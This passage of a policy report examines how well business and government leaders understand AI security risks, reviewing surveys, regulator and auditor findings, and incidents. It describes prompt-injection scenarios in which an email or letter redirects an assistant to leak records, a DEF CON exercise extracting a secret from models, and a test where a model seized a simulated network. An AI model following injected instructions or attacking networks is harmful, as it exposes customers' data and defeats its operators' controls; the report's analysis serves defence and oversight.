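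Much of the security could be built into the product. By default, the assistant could be limited to drafting replies, and could open a customer's record only after separate software had verified who was asking. It could also run in what the NCSC, according to Professional Security, calls a "robust sandbox", which controls the systems and resources an agent can communicate with. The insurer would then be reasonably safe if it did nothing, and the CISO would decide whether to relax any of these limits.

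Safe defaults would help a great deal, but suppliers have little incentive to provide them, because an assistant that updates records unattended makes a better demonstration than one that waits for staff approval. Neither the UK code nor the ETSI standard has a provision on an assistant's default permissions. Adding one would probably protect more organisations than another training course for directors, because it would also cover those whose directors never attend.

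Relying on the CISO is harder. An electrician can refuse to connect a dangerous circuit, but the insurer's CISO would have to take a dispute over bank details to the chief executive. The insurer could give him the power to refuse, but he might then refuse too often, because he would be blamed for a breach and get no credit for the eleven salaries the assistant saves. If the insurer tried to prevent this by letting the head of customer service appeal, the decision would return to the chief executive.

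The board could avoid most of these disputes by adopting a rule in advance, such as "No system that reads mail from strangers may change payment details." The CISO could draft it, and the directors could approve it without knowing how a language model works. The rule would also apply to later purchases. But when a profitable product needs an exception, a director who doesn't know why the rule exists will find it hard to explain why the product shouldn't get one.

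Under these arrangements, leaders would still need to know much less than the vulnerability briefing covers. The chief executive could leave the supplier's code and the choice of testers to others. She would need to know why a permission that looks convenient can be dangerous, mainly for the few occasions when somebody asked her to overrule the CISO.

A letting agency with twelve employees has no CISO. Its owner will probably leave the AI assistant's default settings unchanged, or click "allow" whenever it requests access, so the supplier's defaults make up nearly all of the agency's security policy.

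## What company leaders understand: surveys, tests and inspections

Researchers have tried in four ways to find out how many real executives could explain why a convenient permission can be dangerous. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) surveyed leaders and security specialists about which risks worried them. IANS (2026), which does research for security teams, asked CISOs what they thought of their leaders. The consulting firm EY gave senior executives a short test, described in *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, or APRA (2026), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, examined how some of the largest of them manage AI.

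The table starts with the method that can reveal least about understanding and ends with the one that can reveal most.

| Source | Method | Who took part | Who ran it | The most it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Survey, August to October 2025 | 804 people, including 105 chief executives | The Forum with Accenture, which sells security services | Recognition |
| IANS | Survey, April and May 2026 | 113 CISOs | IANS with Artico Search, which recruits security executives | What CISOs think their leaders understand |
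| EY | Anonymous online survey with a test, mid-2025 | 975 senior executives at companies with revenue above $1 billion | EY, which sells advice on managing AI | Knowledge of which safeguard fits which risk |
| APRA | Supervisory review, late 2025 | Selected large Australian banks, insurers and pension funds | The regulator itself | Whether boards can question what managers tell them |

APRA's review is last in the table because of its method, although its findings about boards are also the only ones there without percentages. Everyone except IANS collected their evidence before the break-in at Lilli, so some of the leaders they studied may have learned a good deal since then.

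### What chief executives say they worry about

The World Economic Forum asked survey respondents whether each of seven cyber risks had increased over the past year, and 87% thought that AI vulnerabilities had, a larger share than for any other risk. The Forum concludes that AI vulnerabilities are the "fastest-growing" risk, but it didn't ask how much each risk had increased. Someone who thought that AI vulnerabilities had grown a little and ransomware enormously would have answered "increased" for both.

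Only 105 of the respondents, or 13%, were chief executives. The rest were 316 CISOs, 123 other senior executives such as chief risk officers, and 260 others, including academics and public-sector security leaders. If all the chief executives had seen no increase and everyone else had seen one, the result would still have been 87%, so the figure is not evidence of what chief executives recognise.

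The chief executives surveyed ranked AI vulnerabilities second among the risks that concerned them most, after fraud and phishing. Ransomware, which they had ranked first a year earlier, dropped out of their top three. CISOs still ranked ransomware first and did not have AI vulnerabilities in their top three. This doesn't fit the common picture of CISOs warning chief executives who ignore them. But a high ranking is not evidence of understanding. Chief executives may worry about AI because they read about it every day, and CISOs about ransomware because they spend their days preventing it. Personal experience may also affect the rankings, since 73% of all respondents said that fraud had affected them or someone they knew in the past year.

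"AI vulnerabilities" could also mean several things. A chief executive who had heard about a break-in like the one at Lilli might reasonably have chosen another option on the list, "exploitation of software vulnerabilities".

The Forum also asked people to pick the one security issue related to generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, that concerned them most. This narrower question separates weaknesses of AI systems from AI-enabled attacks a little better, and the right-hand column below sorts the chief executives' answers by that distinction.

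| Issue | Chief executives | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaks through generative AI | 30% | Some attacks on AI systems, but also employees' mistakes |
| Attackers' growing capabilities | 28% | AI-enabled attacks |
| Technical security of the AI systems themselves | 15% | Weaknesses of AI systems |
| More complicated security governance | 13% | Neither |
| Intellectual property and liability | 9% | Neither |
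| Software supply chain and code development | 6% | Some weaknesses of AI systems, and many of other software |

If all 105 chief executives answered, 15% is about 16 people. Nearly twice as many chose what attackers can do with AI. In a random sample of this size, the margin of error on the 15% would be about seven percentage points either way, but the Forum recruited through its own contacts and partner organisations, so the sample wasn't random.

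The 15% is also a minimum. A chief executive who had the Copilot attack in mind might well have chosen the first option, because the stolen email would have been a data leak. So might one who was thinking of an employee pasting a customer's complaint into a free chatbot, which involves no attacker. Adding the first and last options to the 15% gives 51%, so between 15% and 51% of these chief executives were most worried about something that could be a weakness in their own AI. Narrowing the range would require asking them what they meant.

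Respondents who chose attackers' capabilities may have been right. A company that has bought no AI agents has more to fear from criminals who use AI than from prompt injection. The same answer would be worrying from the home insurer's chief executive in the week she approved the assistant, but the Forum did not ask respondents what they had recently approved.

Attention seems to be moving towards organisations' own use of AI. Since the previous year's survey, the share of all respondents who chose attackers' capabilities has fallen from 47% to 29%, while the share who chose data leaks has risen from 22% to 34%. However, the earlier sample was much smaller, with 321 people according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

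The Forum also divides the chief executives it surveyed by how resilient they considered their organisations. AI vulnerabilities came first among those who rated their resilience as high, but fourth among those who rated it insufficient. The Forum suggests that resilient organisations are more attuned to new risks. That may be true, but the highly resilient group probably had only about 27 people and the less resilient group about 16, so a few different answers could have changed the order. I infer these sizes from the published percentages, which are close to whole numbers of twenty-sevenths for the first group (such as 15%, 41%, 52% and 78%) and sixteenths for the second (such as 6%, 13%, 31%, 56% and 63%). The chief executives also rated their own organisations, so a confident leader of a badly protected company would have been counted in the highly resilient group.

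EY asked executives more directly about familiarity in an earlier survey, published in June (EY, 2025). It reported that 76% of companies were using AI agents or planned to within a year, while 56% of executives were familiar with the risks. If both figures refer to the whole sample, at least 20% of the companies were adopting agents under an executive who wasn't familiar with the risks. The share could be as high as 44% if all the executives at companies not adopting agents were familiar with them. The executives also judged their own knowledge, and "familiar" can mean anything from having seen a headline to being able to trace an attack through a system.

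### Checks before an AI tool goes into use

Some evidence is about what organisations do, which is closer to action as this report uses the term. In the Forum's survey, 64% of respondents said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% the year before.

A rise of 27 points is far too large to be chance, but it could partly reflect a change in who answered. The number of respondents more than doubled between the two surveys, and the number of countries also rose. If the new respondents came from better-organised companies, the share would have risen even if no company had changed anything. A real improvement seems likely, though its size is uncertain, because a great many companies bought AI tools that year and would have had to think about how to approve them.

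According to the World Economic Forum, the 64% consists of 40% of organisations that reviewed their AI tools periodically and 24% that assessed them only once. A single assessment before launch would have missed the insurer's later decision to let its assistant issue refunds. An assessment process can also consist of sending the supplier a questionnaire, like the one Salesloft passed before the Drift thefts.

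Far fewer organisations test their AI systems by attacking them. In a July 2026 benchmark report, IANS and Artico Search found that only 29% had carried out this adversarial testing, and that 74% of AI environments drew data from external sources through plug-ins and similar connections. Indirect prompt injection often arrives through such sources. If both percentages describe the same organisations, at least 45% were feeding external data to AI systems they had never tested this way.

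The 29% and the 64% come from different surveys, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how many organisations assess tools without attacking them. Neither figure shows who made the decision. In some companies the chief executive may have refused to pay for adversarial testing, and in others the CISO may never have proposed it. Either way, most leaders probably work in organisations that have run no such test, so they can't have seen one of their own AI systems fail under attack.

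### What security chiefs say about their leaders

CISOs explain risks such as prompt injection to chief executives, so they have a fair idea of what leaders understand, including gaps that leaders don't report themselves. IANS asked 113 CISOs whether senior leadership had a "fair or good" understanding of AI risk. Among those who were optimistic about managing that risk over the next two years, 80% said yes, compared with 48% of those who were pessimistic.

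IANS thinks this 32-point gap is important. It found only a 12-point gap in the maturity of the organisations' AI security, and concludes that leaders' understanding separates optimists from pessimists better than the quality of the defences does.

Alternatively, CISOs who feel well treated may be optimistic and may also think highly of their leaders, without either opinion having caused the other. The other answers fit this explanation quite well. Optimists were more likely to say that somebody clearly owned AI governance (74% against 40%), that they controlled the AI security budget (81% against 50%), and that their own teams used AI effectively (70% against 38%). These gaps are about the same size as the gap on leaders' understanding. General contentment can't explain everything, since it should also have widened the gap on maturity. But the survey gives little reason to single out leaders'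 understanding from the other things that optimistic CISOs like about their jobs.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, despite the small sample. If the 113 CISOs were split evenly between optimists and pessimists, the margin of error on the gap would be about 17 points.

The wording is a more serious limitation. "Fair" is modest praise that a CISO might give a chief executive who knows that AI can leak data and always asks for advice. "AI risk" also covers more than security. The low scores are therefore more informative than the high ones. About half of the pessimists and a fifth of the optimists did not credit their leaders with even a fair understanding.

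CISOs have their own reasons for saying that leaders don't understand the risk, because it helps explain a small budget. The sponsors have similar interests, since IANS sells research to security teams and Artico Search finds jobs for their heads. Their report recommends that organisations improve executives' understanding and invest in the security team. The CISOs may still be right, but the survey contains only their side. It would be more persuasive if IANS had also asked the chief executives of the same companies what they had understood.

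### A test with five answers

EY tested leaders rather than relying on anyone's opinion of them. It asked respondents to match five AI-related risks with the appropriate controls. In its press release, EY (2025) wrote that, "on average", only 12% answered correctly. This could be taken to mean that executives got about one answer in eight right, which would probably be worse than guessing.

The test was scored all or nothing. According to EY's longer article, 12% of respondents answered all five questions correctly, and IT Brief Asia describes the Singapore result in the same way. An executive with four correct answers counted as a failure, the same as one with none.

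EY found that 12% of executives answered all five questions correctly. The average score could be anywhere from 12%, if the other 88% got every answer wrong, to 82%, if they each missed only one. For a rough estimate within that range, suppose that everyone has the same chance *q* of getting each answer right, and that the answers are independent. The chance of getting all five right is then *q*⁵, and *q*⁵ = 0.12 gives *q* = 0.65. The table shows the same calculation for each role whose score EY's article gives.

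| Role | All five right | Implied share of answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Chief information and technology officers | About 25% | 76% |
| Chief AI and digital officers | 15% | 68% |
| All respondents | 12% | 65% |
| Chief risk officers | 11% | 64% |
| Chief executives and chief operating officers | 6% | 57% |
| Chief marketing officers | 3% | 50% |

The right-hand column is only an illustration. Some executives know more than others, which would make the true shares lower, and some questions were probably harder than others, which would make them higher. But the column shows how the scoring magnifies differences. Chief information and technology officers were about four times as likely as chief executives to get a perfect score, though they may have answered only a third more questions correctly.

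EY says it is concerned that chief risk officers, who are ultimately responsible for AI risks, did slightly worse than average (11% against 12%). With 975 people in ten or eleven roles, there were perhaps 90 chief risk officers, so the difference is about one person. (EY's press release gives both numbers of roles, and two different pairs of months for the survey.) National comparisons are no more reliable, because those samples are also small. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk* reports 17% for the 100 British respondents, and the 7% in Singapore was two people out of 30.

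It is less clear how much of the test was about security. EY's article does not name the five risks. Infosecurity Magazine mentions non-compliance, poor-quality data and cybersecurity vulnerabilities as examples, so at least one of the five probably concerned security, but the others may not have. EY uses "AI risk" broadly. Its respondents most often reported harm to their companies from breaches of AI regulations, setbacks to sustainability goals and biased outputs.

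If only one question was about security, between 12% and 100% of the executives answered it correctly, because the 12% with perfect scores must have got it right. An executive might know exactly why an email assistant should not be able to change bank details, but still miss a perfect score by choosing the wrong control for biased outputs.

The test may also have been hard, or some of its answers debatable. About three-quarters of the chief information and technology officers failed it, even though managing technology is their job. EY, which sells advice on choosing controls, decided which ones were appropriate.

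The result is still some evidence about chief executives. All the respondents had some responsibility for AI, so they should have known more than executives in general, and the chief executives among them did clearly worse than the technical officers. This gap is unsurprising, and it matters mainly when a chief executive has to settle a dispute about controls herself.

The same executives reported that their companies had adopted, on average, seven of the ten measures that EY recommends for using AI responsibly. If that is accurate, companies can put controls in place even when their leaders cannot say what each one is for. This gives some support to those who would rather rely on suppliers and specialists than on educated leaders.

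### What Australia's regulator found

APRA published its findings in April 2026 in a letter to the firms it supervises. It found that boards were very interested in what AI could do for productivity and customers, but many were "still developing the technical literacy required to provide effective challenge" on AI risks. They also relied too heavily on suppliers' presentations and summaries, and did not examine important risks closely enough, such as models that behave unpredictably or AI that affects critical operations.

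APRA's criticism is the best evidence so far that a lack of understanding affects directors' work. It judged boards by whether they could question managers, a standard similar to the "constructive challenge" expected of British directors. The firms had good reason to impress a regulator that can take enforcement action against them, so its criticism is more convincing than praise would have been. They are among Australia's largest financial institutions, with more specialists and stricter supervision than most companies. If their boards struggle, the boards of ordinary companies of similar complexity are unlikely to do better.

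The letter also explains why these directors would find it hard to learn more. Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, particularly agents and automated decisions. Suppliers had often built AI into larger products, so firms struggled to judge its security independently. A director who doubted a supplier's presentation might therefore have had nobody inside the firm to check it. Directors may seem ignorant partly because they lack independent information.

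APRA's review found practical problems as well as gaps in directors' understanding. It lists prompt injection, insecure connections and the manipulation of AI agents among the common ways to attack these firms. Firms had not yet adapted their systems for managing identities and access to AI agents, and their security tests were incomplete. They tended to treat AI as "just another technology". Many therefore seem to have followed only half of the Australian Signals Directorate's advice, managing AI within their existing security frameworks but neglecting the measures specific to AI.

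APRA did not publish the number of firms it reviewed or define "many", so nobody can turn its finding into a percentage. It also did not explain how it assessed directors' literacy. It might have interviewed them, read the minutes or asked their managers, and these methods could give different results. The board shortcomings it mentions concern unpredictable models and critical operations, so a director could have failed APRA's standard and still have understood prompt injection, though that seems unlikely.

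In its letter, APRA described boards' literacy as "still developing", which could include boards that already have some of the literacy they need. The wording in its media release, that many boards "lack" the necessary literacy, is harsher and easier to remember. The letter is the better source to quote because APRA wrote it for the firms that had to act on it.

The firms seemed to find AI-enabled attacks easier to grasp. APRA reports that they clearly recognised the need for a "step change" in their defences against attackers with the most capable new models. Similarly, more of the Forum's chief executives worried about attackers' capabilities than about the security of AI systems themselves. AI-enabled attacks are a stronger form of a threat directors have heard about for twenty years, while an assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's email is a different kind of problem.

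### The people who would do the briefing

Leaders learn about most technical risks from their own staff, and some of the staff have known little about attacks on AI either. In 2020, before most companies had used a large language model, Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations. They found that most machine-learning engineers and most security incident responders lacked the skills to protect machine-learning systems.

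*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises that study and several later ones. Boenisch and colleagues talked to 72 practitioners and found little awareness of security and privacy threats, because making the system work came first. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 and concluded that people had too little contact with such attacks and the tools for studying them. Bieringer and colleagues found that practitioners at small companies often could not clearly separate attacks on a machine-learning model from ordinary security problems. A CISO with the same difficulty might tell a board that the Lilli break-in was an attack on a language model, and the directors would then misunderstand what to fix.

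Kakkad and colleagues then did a small survey, inspired by Kumar's, to find out whether people with a background in security, privacy or machine learning were more concerned about attacks on AI. They recruited 12 professionals through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a message board for their university's alumni, and paid them $5 each for ten minutes.

For each kind of background, the researchers made two comparisons, one for education and one for work experience, using Fisher's exact test. The test gives the probability of a pattern at least as strong as the one observed if background and concern were unrelated. The probabilities were 0.017 and 0.035 for security, below the usual threshold of 0.05, and 0.056 and 0.101 for machine learning, above it. The researchers concluded that concern about these attacks is associated with a background in security but not with a background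 in machine learning alone.

That would matter for briefings, because the engineers who know most about a model may be the wrong people to explain its dangers. But a sample of 12 people is too small to establish it. With six independent comparisons, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05 by luck. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.008. Neither security result is below that, and only one of the two privacy results is, at 0.001. The difference between 0.035 and 0.056 could also be due to a single person's answer. And people who volunteer for a survey after seeing a poster at a security conference are probably more concerned about security than most.

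The older interviews are better evidence, but since then many engineers have worked with language models every day, and security staff have had several years of warnings about prompt injection. Even so, many of them confuse it with SQL injection, as David C observed, and APRA's findings about risk and audit teams are no more encouraging. The home insurer shouldn't assume that its CISO can explain the assistant's weaknesses just because he has had a long career in security. If he can't show how an email would get from the mailbox to the customer's record, he needs to work that out with the supplier's engineers before he briefs anyone else.

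### AI tools that nobody approved

Executives' own use of AI might reveal more than their survey answers. A chief executive who bans unapproved chatbots, then pastes draft accounts into one on her phone, recognises the risk but evidently hasn't changed her behaviour. Her unapproved use would also be more dangerous than most employees', because she has access to board papers, takeover plans and complaints about senior staff.

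APRA and EY both looked at unapproved or loosely supervised AI, but their published findings don't report on executives separately from everyone else. APRA was concerned about staff at large financial firms who used AI tools outside approved controls. Many firms relied on a written policy, or on finding out afterwards, although they could have blocked the tools technically. A written policy depends on people obeying it, and the most senior people are the hardest to correct.

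EY asked about employees who build their own AI agents with tools that need little or no programming. Of the companies surveyed, 32% prohibit this. Of those that allow it, 60% have formal organisation-wide rules, and only half say they have a clear view of what employees are building. Among the companies with a ban, 12% admit that they can't see whether people obey it, which is about 4% of the whole sample. This low figure is weak evidence that the other companies with bans can detect violations, because an executive who has never found an unapproved agent would give the same answer whether the company had excellent monitoring or none.

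These figures do show a gap between what leaders have decided and what they can check. If half of the companies that permit home-made agents can't see them clearly, their leaders have accepted a risk without knowing how many agents there are or what those agents can access. The home insurer could carefully restrict its email assistant and still have an agent, built by someone in claims, with access to the same records.

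### Comparing a leader's answer with her own system

None of the WEF, IANS, EY or APRA asked a leader about a particular AI system that she had approved. A researcher could do this fairly easily by asking a chief executive the question from earlier in this report, "If an email told the assistant to send out another customer's file, what would stop it?" The researcher would record the answer, then ask the CISO to show which permissions the assistant has. If the chief executive said that the assistant could open only the sender's record, but it could open every customer's, she would be wrong about the main point, however well she might do on a general test.

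A few hundred such interviews would give a usable figure. Even with 100 leaders chosen at random, the margin of error would be at most about ten percentage points either way, small enough to distinguish 20% of leaders understanding their own systems from 60%. The main difficulty would be persuading leaders to take part, because a chief executive has little to gain from letting a stranger record that she misunderstood a system she approved. A regulator like APRA could include the question in its next review.

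The researcher could also ask for the minutes of the meeting that approved the system, because none of the four studies can show whether a leader was unaware of a risk or knowingly accepted it.

Small companies are also largely missing. EY surveyed only companies with revenue above $1 billion, and APRA chose large institutions. The Forum included organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, but these can still be far larger than a letting agency with twelve.

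## What government leaders understand

Researchers have measured much less about ministers and agency heads than about company executives. EY's flawed test of five risks seems to have no counterpart in government. Most of the useful evidence, much of it British, comes from auditors and parliamentary committees, who examine organisations rather than individuals and usually ask about cybersecurity in general. This evidence shows fairly well how departments handle security risks, but gives little indication of whether the people in charge could explain prompt injection.

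### What British auditors found

*Government cyber resilience* (2025), from the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, is the fullest of these audits. It examined whether departments' defences were keeping pace with attackers, and found that departments' leaders had not always recognised how cyber risk affected their strategic goals. The most senior boards often had no digital leader and no director with cyber expertise.

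"Not always" could describe two departments or twenty. The auditors were judging value for money, so they asked whether departments had given security the right priority, not what individual officials knew. The trade body techUK's summary, *National Audit Office report into Government Cyber Resilience Published*, more bluntly blames a shortage of digital skills among senior leaders for departments' failure to fully understand the effects of cyber risk. That is plausible, but a board without an expert may still understand its risks.

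The audit has better evidence on the systems themselves. Until 2023, departments graded their own security, and officials at the centre of government used those grades to estimate that 25% of organisations met the minimum standards. A new scheme called GovAssure then added independent reviewers. In its first year, 35 departments assessed 72 systems they considered critical. The reviewers checked 58 of these and found serious gaps in basics such as tracking equipment and software, watching for intruders and planning a response. Officials told ministers that the risk to government was extremely high.

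After that, ministers had clearly been warned, but several of the decisions the auditors criticised were about money. Since January 2023 some departments had cut back their security programmes to pay for other priorities, and by March 2024, 120 of departments' 228 outdated systems had no fully funded repair plan. This fits the view that leaders lack the means to act, though a leader who didn't understand what a programme protected would probably cut it first.

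Nearly two years later, the auditors published a wider report on risk management. It found that leaders still don't always understand the cyber risks in their own risk registers or how those risks relate to their goals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Watchdog Urges Government to Embed Risk Management into Decision Making* (2026). Many departments have defined how much risk they are willing to take, but only 47% of the risk professionals polled said this informs decisions. In June 2026, most departments reported that most of their main risks were outside their own limits.

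Most of the main risks exceed the limit, so it has little effect. A department might stay outside it because its leaders don't understand the entry in the register, or because they understand it but can't afford the remedy. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the auditors' suggestion that old technology and staff shortages may be to blame. The British Library had identified outside companies' growing access to its systems as a risk and planned changes, but attackers broke in before it made them. Somebody there understood the problem, so the delay mattered more than any ignorance.

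The National Audit Office concludes that recent progress has mostly been in tools, frameworks and processes, and that these are not enough without supportive leadership and open discussion of concerns. A department can therefore have an excellent risk register even if its permanent secretary has never asked about the risks in it.

### From a minister's idea to a working assistant

Suppose a minister wants a benefits office to answer letters faster, and her officials propose an AI assistant that reads each letter, opens the claimant's record and drafts a reply. Several people are supposed to check the assistant's security before and after launch, and the audits give some idea of where those checks fail.

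Officials first write a business case. The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* offers guidance on business cases, governance, quality assurance and managing risk. The department's accounting officer, normally its most senior civil servant, is responsible for decisions that protect its security. If the minister insists on a project that the accounting officer considers poor value or unworkable, Treasury rules let the accounting officer ask the minister for a written direction. That would be an unusually clear record of who had been warned and who had overruled the warning. But someone would first have to raise a concern about prompt injection with the accounting officer and explain how it affects the project's value or feasibility.

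The project team then chooses a supplier and builds the service. Central government's Secure by Design approach is meant to build security into new digital services from the start. In January 2025 the National Audit Office reported that officials did not expect the approach to begin improving services across the public sector until 2026. A department could easily have bought an AI assistant before then.

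The department's risk specialists should also have a say, but 58% of those the auditors polled said that departments typically bring them in too late to shape decisions. The auditors also found little evidence that the specialists' advice had changed major decisions. The heads of risk teams are often too junior to attend the meetings where senior people make decisions. People who want more influence will complain that they have too little, just as the CISOs in the IANS survey had reasons to criticise their leaders. The auditors' own finding is more persuasive because it doesn't rely on those complaints.

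GovAssure may never examine the assistant after launch. Departments choose which of their most important systems to put through the scheme, and each chose about two in the first year. The benefits payment system would surely qualify, but an assistant that drafts letters might not, even if it could open every record in that system.

The last check is the department's audit and risk assurance committee, which independently advises the board and the accounting officer. The National Audit Office wrote its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) for these committees. Government Transformation's *NAO publishes good practice guidance for public sector AI adoption* reports that the guide warns that badly governed AI could endanger personal data and security, and lists questions for the committees to consider. But the National Audit Office's later report on risk found that some committee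 members lack skills in fast-changing areas such as cybersecurity.

The National Audit Office's *Cyber security and resilience* (2025), an earlier guide for the same committees, says that good oversight depends on asking the right questions rather than on deep technical expertise. That is right, but members also need to recognise a poor answer. A committee member could ask whether the assistant has been tested against prompt injection, and the project manager could truthfully answer that the supplier's filter had stopped 99% of the attempts. That answer is poor because an attacker can keep sending letters until one gets through. At least one person in the room has to be able to ask what the assistant could open if the filter failed.

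It may also be unclear who is responsible. In April 2026 Michael Brunton-Spall, the government's deputy CISO, told the House of Lords' National Resilience Committee (2026, uncorrected transcript) that responsibility for cyber risks, including responsibility for suppliers, had been unclear across government. A plan published that January was meant to clarify this. By October, MPs were worried about leadership of digital projects more generally. The government had abolished its science and technology department, and the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) records the chair's complaint that this had deepened doubts about who was in charge.

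Outsiders can't easily check how departments make these choices. The UK has a public website where government bodies describe the algorithms they use in making decisions. It held 33 records in March 2025 and 125 a year later, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026). Even a complete set of records might not show what a minister asked before approving a system.

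### Training the buyers or appointing experts

The AI Training Act, which the US Congress passed in 2022, requires the Office of Management and Budget to provide AI training for federal employees who manage programmes, buy and test systems, or handle contracts. The training must cover how AI works, its benefits, and its risks. The Act's examples of risks are discrimination and privacy.

A buyer who has taken such a course may know enough to ask a supplier for better terms. But the law is mainly for people who rank below those who decide how much access an agency's AI system should have. The "authorizing official" who formally accepts a system's risk needs the knowledge more than most contract managers do, and so does an agency head who might press for an early launch. A course could also cover every topic the law lists without mentioning prompt injection. By contrast, DORA, the EU law on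 financial firms, requires directors themselves to train.

British MPs have mostly asked instead for experts in senior posts. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines whether departments spend money well, questioned senior officials at its March 2025 hearing, *Government Cyber Resilience*, including the interim Government Chief Digital Officer. It published its report in May. Departments had underestimated the threat, according to Civil Service World's *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn*. The committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, wanted specialists "at the top level of every department" to make the whole civil service more alert. The committee also asked how the Cabinet Office was helping accounting officers to appoint people with the right experience, SC Media UK reports.

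The committee had already recommended a digital expert on every departmental board in 2023. The auditors found in January 2025 that many boards still had none, and the committee repeated the point that May, as Computer Weekly reported. In 2026 the committee noted that the appointments had still not happened. Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of official correspondence suggests that the government now expects digital leaders on boards by December 2026. This is weak evidence, because it is only a summary and the date has already moved.

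Pay is part of the difficulty. The committee criticised the government, saying it was unwilling to pay enough for good security staff. One in three cyber roles was vacant or filled by temporary staff. Departments that can't fill those jobs will struggle to find people who have both technical knowledge and the standing to contradict a minister.

One expert on a board would help most with judging answers. She could tell the others that a filter that blocks 99% of attacks is no reason to give an assistant access to every claimant's record. The other members might then leave the subject to her, but a board should take that risk if its only alternative is the supplier's presentation. Anyone can also check whether a department has carried out the committee's recommendation, which is another advantage over a training course.

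### A cyber chief and ChatGPT

An official's conduct can reveal things that audits miss, though usually only about that person. On 27 January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, had put sensitive contracting documents into a public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. According to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*, the uploads set off internal security alerts and a review by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department. The account came from four DHS officials.

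MeriTalk's *CISA confirms acting director used ChatGPT under short term exception* reports CISA's reply that its acting director "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place" and that the use was short-term and limited. The agency normally blocks ChatGPT, and Coyer's *Cyber chief turns to ChatGPT as public AI tools tempt executives* describes the acting director's access as a temporary exception. CISA added that he had last used it in mid-July 2025, which The American Bazaar's *Indian American acting cyber chief accused of leaking sensitive files* (2026) took as a challenge to Politico's timeline. The same article notes that the outcome of the DHS review is not known.

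The danger was that government documents would end up on a company's computers, beyond the government's control. He had permission, so this was not shadow AI, and nobody tricked ChatGPT or broke into it, so it was not an attack on an AI system. A leader can understand the danger of losing control of documents without knowing anything about how a language model works, so the episode is poor evidence of whether leaders understand prompt injection or data poisoning.

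It could still be evidence of a gap between knowing a rule and following it, depending on what the permission covered. In a letter on 5 February, Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Gottumukkala why he had sought permission, what guidance he had received, how his use compared with what was permitted, and what he had uploaded. If the guidance ruled out contracting documents, the director of a security agency ignored a written restriction. If it allowed them, whoever drafted the exception deserves at least some of the blame. If there was no guidance, the agency lifted a block for its most senior official without telling him what he was allowed to do.

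The alerts worked without depending on the director's judgment, which supports those who want security to rely as little as possible on what leaders understand. But a person decided to grant the exception that let him past the block, and a junior employee would probably have found it harder to get one.

### More than 1,300 flaws in government software

On 1 December 2026, a British government spokesperson confirmed that AI tools had found more than 1,300 security flaws across 18 departments, according to CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws*. One flaw might have let an outsider run malicious code on a government digital service. The spokesperson said that departments had fixed all the critical weaknesses and that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the flaws.

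In this trial, called Project Dromos, the government used AI to look for flaws in its own software. The trial didn't count weaknesses in the government's AI systems, and its totals don't separate AI products from other software. *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie* (Moise, 2026) cites parliamentary documents that give the exact number of flaws as 1,352, in 548 code repositories, where programmers store their work. That is about two and a half flaws per repository. Such a search might find a flaw like the one in Lilli's database, but it would not find prompt injection in the same way.

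In an earlier exercise, staff used AI models to search the public code of nine departments and made 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*. That is about £32 a finding, excluding salaries. Some of the flaws were already known, and other safeguards compensated for them. The models also produced suspected flaws faster than people could check them, so the main expense was checking and repair.

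A minister could have known whether anyone was looking for flaws in the 548 repositories, even though she couldn't have known about any individual flaw. This search was so cheap and found so much that earlier searches had probably been too few or too shallow, which fits Richard Horne's complaint about weaknesses that organisations have tolerated. The results don't show whether ministers had refused to pay for a better search or had never heard that one was possible.

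The government has since found another £24 million to extend AI-powered defences, though leaders had more than the pilot in mind. The day before the figures came out, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there were signs that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, and he ordered a review of the government's defences. IT之家's *英国政府用 AI 对计算机系统进行安全测试，揪出 1300 多个安全漏洞* reports that several experts think occasional scans like Project Dromos can no longer keep pace with the way AI is changing cybercrime. Even if a department fixed every flaw in its code, it would still have to decide what its AI assistants may open.

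### Showing legislators an attack

Legislators seldom approve AI systems, but they write the rules for buying them and question the ministers who approve them. They usually hear about attacks that use AI. At the Lords hearing in April 2026, the member who raised AI told the witnesses that she was only beginning to get to grips with it in cybersecurity, and that a lecture had persuaded her AI would soon out-think human opponents. Her candid admission is more useful evidence than most survey answers. But the lecture was a general warning about powerful AI, and a legislator could accept all of it without learning how a letter might make a department's AI assistant leak a claimant's file.

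Brunton-Spall answered by describing a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Before Anthropic released its model Mythos, the institute gave it access to a simulated network, and the model took control of the network without human help. He was careful to tell the committee that the institute had made the network vulnerable on purpose, and that the model didn't seem to find new ways into well-defended networks. But his example was again about AI as the attacker. He said he would write to government leaders that day to tell them that AI speeds up attacks and that they should concentrate on the basics. The advice is sound for that threat, but a department could follow it and still give an AI assistant far too much access.

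The best-known public demonstration of weaknesses in AI models took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. At the event, which the White House supported, visitors tried to make language models from several leading companies misbehave. One task was to get a model to reveal a credit card number it had been told to keep secret. A legislator who watched a stranger succeed in a few minutes would have seen why a written instruction is a weak safeguard. But the organisers designed the event to find faults in the models, not to measure what officials learned from it.

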